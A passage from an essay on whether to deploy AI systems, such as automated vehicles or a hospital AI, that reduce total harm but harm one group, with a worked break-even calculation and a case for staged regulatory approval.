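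That argument assumes the system reduces total harm now. Koopman and Widen describe a more controversial case, in which early automated vehicles are more dangerous than human drivers but might lead to much safer vehicles later. Today's road users would then bear a risk for the sake of future road users, who may never receive the benefit. In the British commissions' consultations, nobody argued that the economic or social benefits of automated driving would justify more road injuries.

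When a known fault harms one group, the harm caused by waiting depends on how long a repair takes and whether anyone will make it after launch. Suppose a redesign that returns group B to its baseline takes six months. The hospital could launch the AI system now and replace it when the redesign is ready. Compared with waiting, this would reduce total harms by 150 but add 30 in group B. If the hospital can restrict the system to group A until then, it would prevent 180 harms and add none.

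Launching early may also remove the pressure to finish the redesign. If the hospital launches now and never fixes the fault, total harm is 800 a year. If it waits, it has 550 harms in the first six months and 740 a year after that. The totals are equal when

800*t* = 550 + 740(*t* − 0.5)

which gives *t* = 3 years. Before then, waiting has caused more harm overall, and afterward it has caused less. Even someone who cares only about total harm could therefore prefer to wait, if a launch would make the repair unlikely and the system will run for more than three years.

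Regulators also cannot demand proof that every group is safe before allowing any use. The commissions cite a calculation by the research organization RAND that it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to show that road deaths were 20 percent below the American average. Showing the same reduction for a group that suffers a tenth of those deaths would take roughly ten times as many miles. A regulator can instead allow a small fleet at first, look for hazards to each group in tests and near-misses, and allow more vehicles only as the evidence grows.
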